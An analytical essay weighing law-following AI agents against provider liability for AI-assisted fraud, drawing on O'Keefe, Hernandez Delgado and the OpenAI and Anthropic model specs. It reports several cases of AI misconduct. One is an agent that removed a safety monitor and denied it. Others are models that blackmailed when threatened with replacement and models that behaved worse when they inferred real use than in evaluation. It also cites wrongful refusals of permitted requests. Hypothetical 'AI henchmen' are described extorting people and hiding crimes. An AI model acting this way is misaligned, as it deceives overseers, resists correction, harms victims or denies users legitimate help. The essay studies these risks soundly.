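The case for law-following AI agents is strongest for those that do government work. For agents that serve private people, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) takes no strong position on what the rules should be, because police and lawsuits can probably restrain private wrongdoers fairly well. The longer article presents the proposal as a complement to liability and doesn't call for changing liability rules. Replacing liability with law-following assistants would therefore go further than the proposal. The idea still needs an answer, because a provider that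 has built such an assistant will ask why it should also pay for the frauds that get through.

### Duties without rights

The law currently imposes no duties on AI agents, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose making them "legal actors". The law would treat an agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, without giving it any rights. Roughly the reverse is already true of young children, who have many legal protections and few obligations.

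One objection is that an AI is a tool, and nobody blames the knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Fraud also requires intent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer an agent's intent from evidence, as they do with people. A court might treat an agent as knowing whatever was in its input, look at the instructions it received, or read the reasoning it wrote before acting. Inferring intent would be easy in the pensioner fraud, where the user supplied the victims' addresses, a false story and his own account number.

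Giving AI agents legal duties could make some liability claims easier. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrongful, so a similar claim over an AI agent needs a way to call the agent's conduct wrongful. Such duties wouldn't help the pensioners unless a court treated the provider, as well as the user, as the agent's principal.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal half of the proposal is the easy one. A Spanish investment fund isn't a legal person, but people can sue it, regulators can fine it, and it has its own assets to pay from. An AI agent could have a similar pool of assets. That would help the pensioners a great deal, but it is a form of liability with a compulsory deposit, and the provider would be an obvious candidate to fund it.

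### AI henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AIs with "AI henchmen", loyal agents that obey the law only when doing so serves their principal. A henchman would still avoid crimes that weren't worth the risk, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because he doesn't want the police to search his car.

In a fictional scenario set in 2028, a 16-year-old called Kendall tells an online group that his $1,000 of cryptocurrency is now worth over $100,000. An AI agent in the group, which works for criminals, finds out who he is, makes fake pornographic pictures of him, and threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows unless he pays within a day. He sends $90,000. The criminals had told the agent only to look for people with large recent gains and extort them.

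An AI henchman could be more useful to criminals than a human accomplice. The accomplice might testify against his boss in return for a shorter sentence, but an AI has no such incentive because it can't be sentenced. Its memory may also be erasable. It could even hide its crimes from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for AI henchmen, agents willing to break the law for their principals, even though most people wouldn't want one. They reason that every legal restraint limits what an agent can do for its principal, and that many ordinary people might not mind if an agent cut a few corners for them. This is consistent with the delegation experiments, in which people tended to pick dishonest helpers.

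### Why punishing the principal may not be enough

Punishing the user of any obedient assistant leaves a gap when the harm is hard to trace or the user can't pay. The gap is widest when a government gives the orders. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have had a legal duty to refuse and could have gone to prison for obeying. The AI agents face no such penalty, and the president may have immunity.

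Smaller abuses would be harder to notice. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give the example of tax agents that choose the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of the decision. Even if a victim finds out, immunity rules block many claims against the state and its officials. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also object in principle to officials treating the law as a set of prices, because an official should refuse an illegal order, and paying for it afterwards isn't enough.

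Provider liability wouldn't close much of this gap. The audited taxpayer may never learn that an AI chose her, let alone which company made it. American courts also protect some government contractors from claims over equipment built to the government's specifications. A refusal works without anyone having to sue, which is the best argument for the proposal.

But law-following AI works only if the government can't replace an agent that refuses. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if the agents pass a test of law-following before deployment. A president who controlled the testers could weaken the test, and one who had a model's files could remove its refusal training. It is also unclear what an agent should do when the government's lawyers tell it that an order is legal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the requirement would intrude on the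 president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

### When the law is unclear, contradictory or unjust

A law-following assistant can refuse only what it recognises as illegal, so a fraudster who splits a scheme into innocent-looking requests may still get its help. The assistant works better as a safeguard when it carries out the whole scheme itself, because an agent that sends the messages and answers the replies has seen enough to recognise the fraud.

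Hernandez Delgado points out that O'Keefe and colleagues say little about whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for loopholes. If told not to impersonate a bank, it might write as an invented "Pension Security Desk" instead. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what the law is for, which takes moral and social judgement. Hernandez Delgado thinks this "collapses back into value alignment", the attempt to give AI good values, and so brings back the disputes the proposal was meant to avoid.

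Judges face the same difficulty, and they limit the influence of their own values with methods such as reasoning from earlier cases and rules about which sources an interpreter may use. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including O'Keefe, 2026) proposes adapting these methods for AI. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. For fraud, that is probably enough, since people argue much less about the purpose of fraud law than about what is good in general.

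The laws that apply to an assistant can also conflict. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might govern an AI system, including where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. Even within one country, California licenses cannabis shops that American federal law has long prohibited, so an assistant asked to write a business plan for one has to decide whether to follow state or federal law. Keeping to a core of laws that nearly every country shares, such as those against stealing pensioners' savings, avoids most of these conflicts.

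Unjust laws are a harder problem. An assistant that obeyed every law would refuse to help a journalist criticise the president in a country where doing so is a crime. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with the law as a "lower bound", to which developers can add other ethical limits. Adding limits doesn't help the journalist, who needs fewer of them. Leaving such laws off the list of those an assistant must follow would help, but someone would have to decide which laws to leave off.

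Who writes that list affects the main argument for using law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan prefer the law to companies' own values because democratic institutions produce it. They mention the backlash after Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers, which many people saw as a company imposing its politics. If a provider picks which laws its assistant follows, it is again imposing its own view, though with fewer options to choose from. A democratic legislature could pick them with more authority.

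### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

Leading providers no longer try to build a purely obedient assistant. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey users and the developers who build on them, except in certain categories of harmful request. It also set "root" rules that nobody could override, mostly prohibitions on things like causing physical harm and breaking the law.

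A new version of OpenAI's Model Spec followed in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as built on five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The model must also consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the circumstances of the people they affect.

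Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority basically unchanged. In describing the root rules, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws", and it has added a note that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task. When a user is about to do something foolish, the model should warn them and then let them decide. So the model should let the bank employee send an ugly notice if she insists, but it should refuse to help the fraudster with his even if he insists.

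Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude, which it rewrote in January 2026. It also generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses that build on Claude, then to users. Claude should treat a business's instructions roughly as an employee treats those of a reasonably trusted employer. A few prohibitions are absolute, including those on help with weapons of mass destruction and on sexual images of children. Otherwise Claude has to weigh the benefits of helping against the likelihood and severity of harm, and consider how much difference its help would make. Respect for the rule of law is one of several values it weighs.

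The two companies would want the same answer for the fraudster and the bank employee, but they are more likely to differ over the journalist. OpenAI's rule against violating applicable laws could give its model a reason to refuse her, depending on which laws count as applicable, whereas Anthropic leaves Claude more room to decide that the law is bad. Mowshowitz describes the difference as rules versus character, and thinks it has widened. OpenAI's approach is therefore closer to law-following AI. It is also easier for outsiders to check, because it is simpler to tell whether a model broke a rule than whether it showed good judgement.

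To prevent state misuse, Anthropic asks Claude to do more than follow the law. In its constitution, it compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a seizure of power has always needed, and asks it to refuse to help with an illegitimate one, even if Anthropic makes the request. This applies even when a government first changes the law to make its actions legal, which would give a strictly law-following agent no reason to refuse.

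Rules written for easy cases won't settle difficult ones. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult requests. Those requests are also the ones providers and victims would fight over in court.

### Does training make assistants follow the rules?

OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before the new version came out, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

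Models refuse most blatantly illegal requests. Hernandez Delgado cites a 2025 study that gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of the laws of war, such as attacks on civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of them, and the best refused more than 98 per cent. But a criminal can ask more than once. If an assistant refuses 98 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 50 times has about a 64 per cent chance of getting help at least once. To catch that person, the provider would have to monitor accounts for repeated attempts rather than rely on the assistant's refusals.

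Anthropic's research gives some reason to hope that training can make assistants behave well in situations unlike those they were trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, although the training looked quite different from the test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score on that test improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not.

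That last result is a problem for any law that relies on a fixed test, since the easiest way to pass would be to train on something similar. The study also measured how Claude behaved in its own dilemmas, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a model will refuse a criminal. Success like this may not be typical. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The admission is more credible because Anthropic has strong reasons to want the opposite to be true. An assistant trained to refuse to write fake bank warnings might still write the pensioners fake letters from the tax office.

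#### Performative compliance

Hernandez Delgado's main objection is that a legal requirement could reward AI models for appearing to follow the law. Such "performative compliance" would last only as long as someone was checking. Hernandez Delgado cites an experiment on 25 models in which five were more likely to produce harmful output when they inferred that they were in real use than when they inferred that they were being evaluated. In another experiment, researchers put 16 models in simulated companies and threatened to replace them or gave them goals that conflicted with the company's. Every major model did something harmful, such as blackmail, in at least some runs, and direct orders not to do so only partly worked.

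Those models acted on their own rather than for a criminal user, so the experiments don't measure how often an assistant would help with fraud. But they make it hard to trust a single test before release. Hernandez Delgado would respond with repeated tests in varied conditions, monitoring after release and a power to withdraw the model. Similarly, the legal system has police as well as schools because it doesn't assume that people will obey the law.

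Liability is another possible response, because damages depend on what happened to real people. Suppose an assistant refuses 99 per cent of fraudulent requests in tests but only 90 per cent in use. Out of 10,000 such requests, 1,000 will succeed, rather than the 100 expected from the tests. A provider that only has to pass the test has no reason to look for the other 900. Having to pay for its users' frauds would give it one, as long as the victims can trace the frauds back to it. A law that gave immunity to every certified provider would remove this incentive.

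### Three regimes compared

The table compares three ways of dealing with a harmful user. Under pure fidelity, the assistant does whatever its user intends and only the user is liable. Under the law-following regime, the state requires assistants to refuse unlawful acts, and providers are not liable if an assistant fails to refuse. Under the third, the provider is liable and may design its assistant however it likes.

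| | Pure fidelity, user liable | Law-following design, provider not liable | Provider liable, design left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | The user, if victims can find him and he can pay. Otherwise the victims | There is less harm, but victims bear what remains if the user can't pay | The provider and its customers, if victims can prove their case |
| Who decides what the assistant refuses? | The user | Legislators and courts in principle. In practice, also whoever trains and tests the model | The provider, with an eye on what courts may punish |
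| What happens when a refusal fails? | There was no refusal to fail | A regulator may demand repairs, but victims get nothing from the provider | The provider pays, so it has a reason to fix the problem |
| Does it restrain a government? | Hardly, because officials' assistants obey illegal orders | Yes, if the agent really refuses and officials can't replace it | A little, because of immunity and secrecy |

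Pure fidelity does worst by nearly every measure. Its advantage is that nobody second-guesses the user, which has some value for the bank employee and the journalist.

The choice between the other two depends heavily on whether victims can prove that an assistant was involved. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each try to steal $1,000 with an assistant's help, and none has any money to repay victims. A law-following design would cost the provider $200,000 and stop 900 of them, none of whom would go elsewhere. Any liability is strict. The next table shows how much the victims lose after any compensation.

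| Regime | Every victim can prove the link | One victim in ten can prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Pure fidelity | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Law-following design only | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Provider liability only | $0 | $900,000 |
| Both | $0 | $90,000 |

If every victim can prove the link between the assistant and their loss, a liable provider builds the law-following design without being told to, because $200,000 of safeguards saves it $900,000 in damages. If only one in ten can prove it, the same safeguards save the provider $90,000, so it doesn't build them, and most victims get nothing. The pensioners are probably closer to the second case, since few people who fall for a scam email know what wrote it.

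The example leaves out displacement, which weakens every regime that relies on refusals. O'Keefe and colleagues mention technical measures that would keep henchmen off large computing facilities. These measures could make the biggest models harder to run, but not a small model on a laptop.

### Substitutes or complements?

Law-following design and liability are partly substitutes. The better an assistant is at refusing harmful requests, the less harm its provider has to pay for. Where victims can easily prove their claims, liability already gives providers a reason to build assistants that refuse, so requiring them to do so adds little. A provider could fairly argue that it shouldn't bear the full cost of both when either would be enough.

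Liability and law-following design tend to fail in different cases. Liability does little about harms that nobody traces to the assistant, or about governments that nobody can sue, but a refusal works in both cases. Law-following design is weak against attacks that testers didn't foresee, and when models behave better in tests than in use. Liability helps there because it gives the provider a reason to keep improving the assistant after testing ends, and gives victims some compensation.

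Liability and law-following assistants could also make each other work better. A court deciding whether a provider took reasonable care could ask whether the assistant did something that would plainly have been a crime for a human clerk with the same information. That question is easier for a judge than what error rate a filter should have. Hernandez Delgado notes that tests of legal compliance would produce logs of refusals, which investigators could later use. A victim's lawyer could also use them to show, for example, that the assistant had refused a fraudster twelve times before it helped him.

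If law-following assistants refused almost every request for unlawful help, immunity for their providers might still be worth considering, because the remaining harm could be too small to justify the lawsuits. The evidence on training suggests that assistants are some way from that level of reliability. Even with immunity, somebody would have to compensate the few remaining victims, perhaps through a fund that providers paid into.

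Combining law-following assistants with liability would probably increase wrongful refusals. These were already common in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite. The model refused 85 to 99 per cent of the requests it should have refused, but complied with only 71 to 85 per cent of those it should have accepted. Newer models may do better, and the test requests were presumably harder to judge than most of what people ask. Hernandez Delgado would count wrongful refusals in the same test as wrongful help, so that a provider couldn't pass by refusing everyone.
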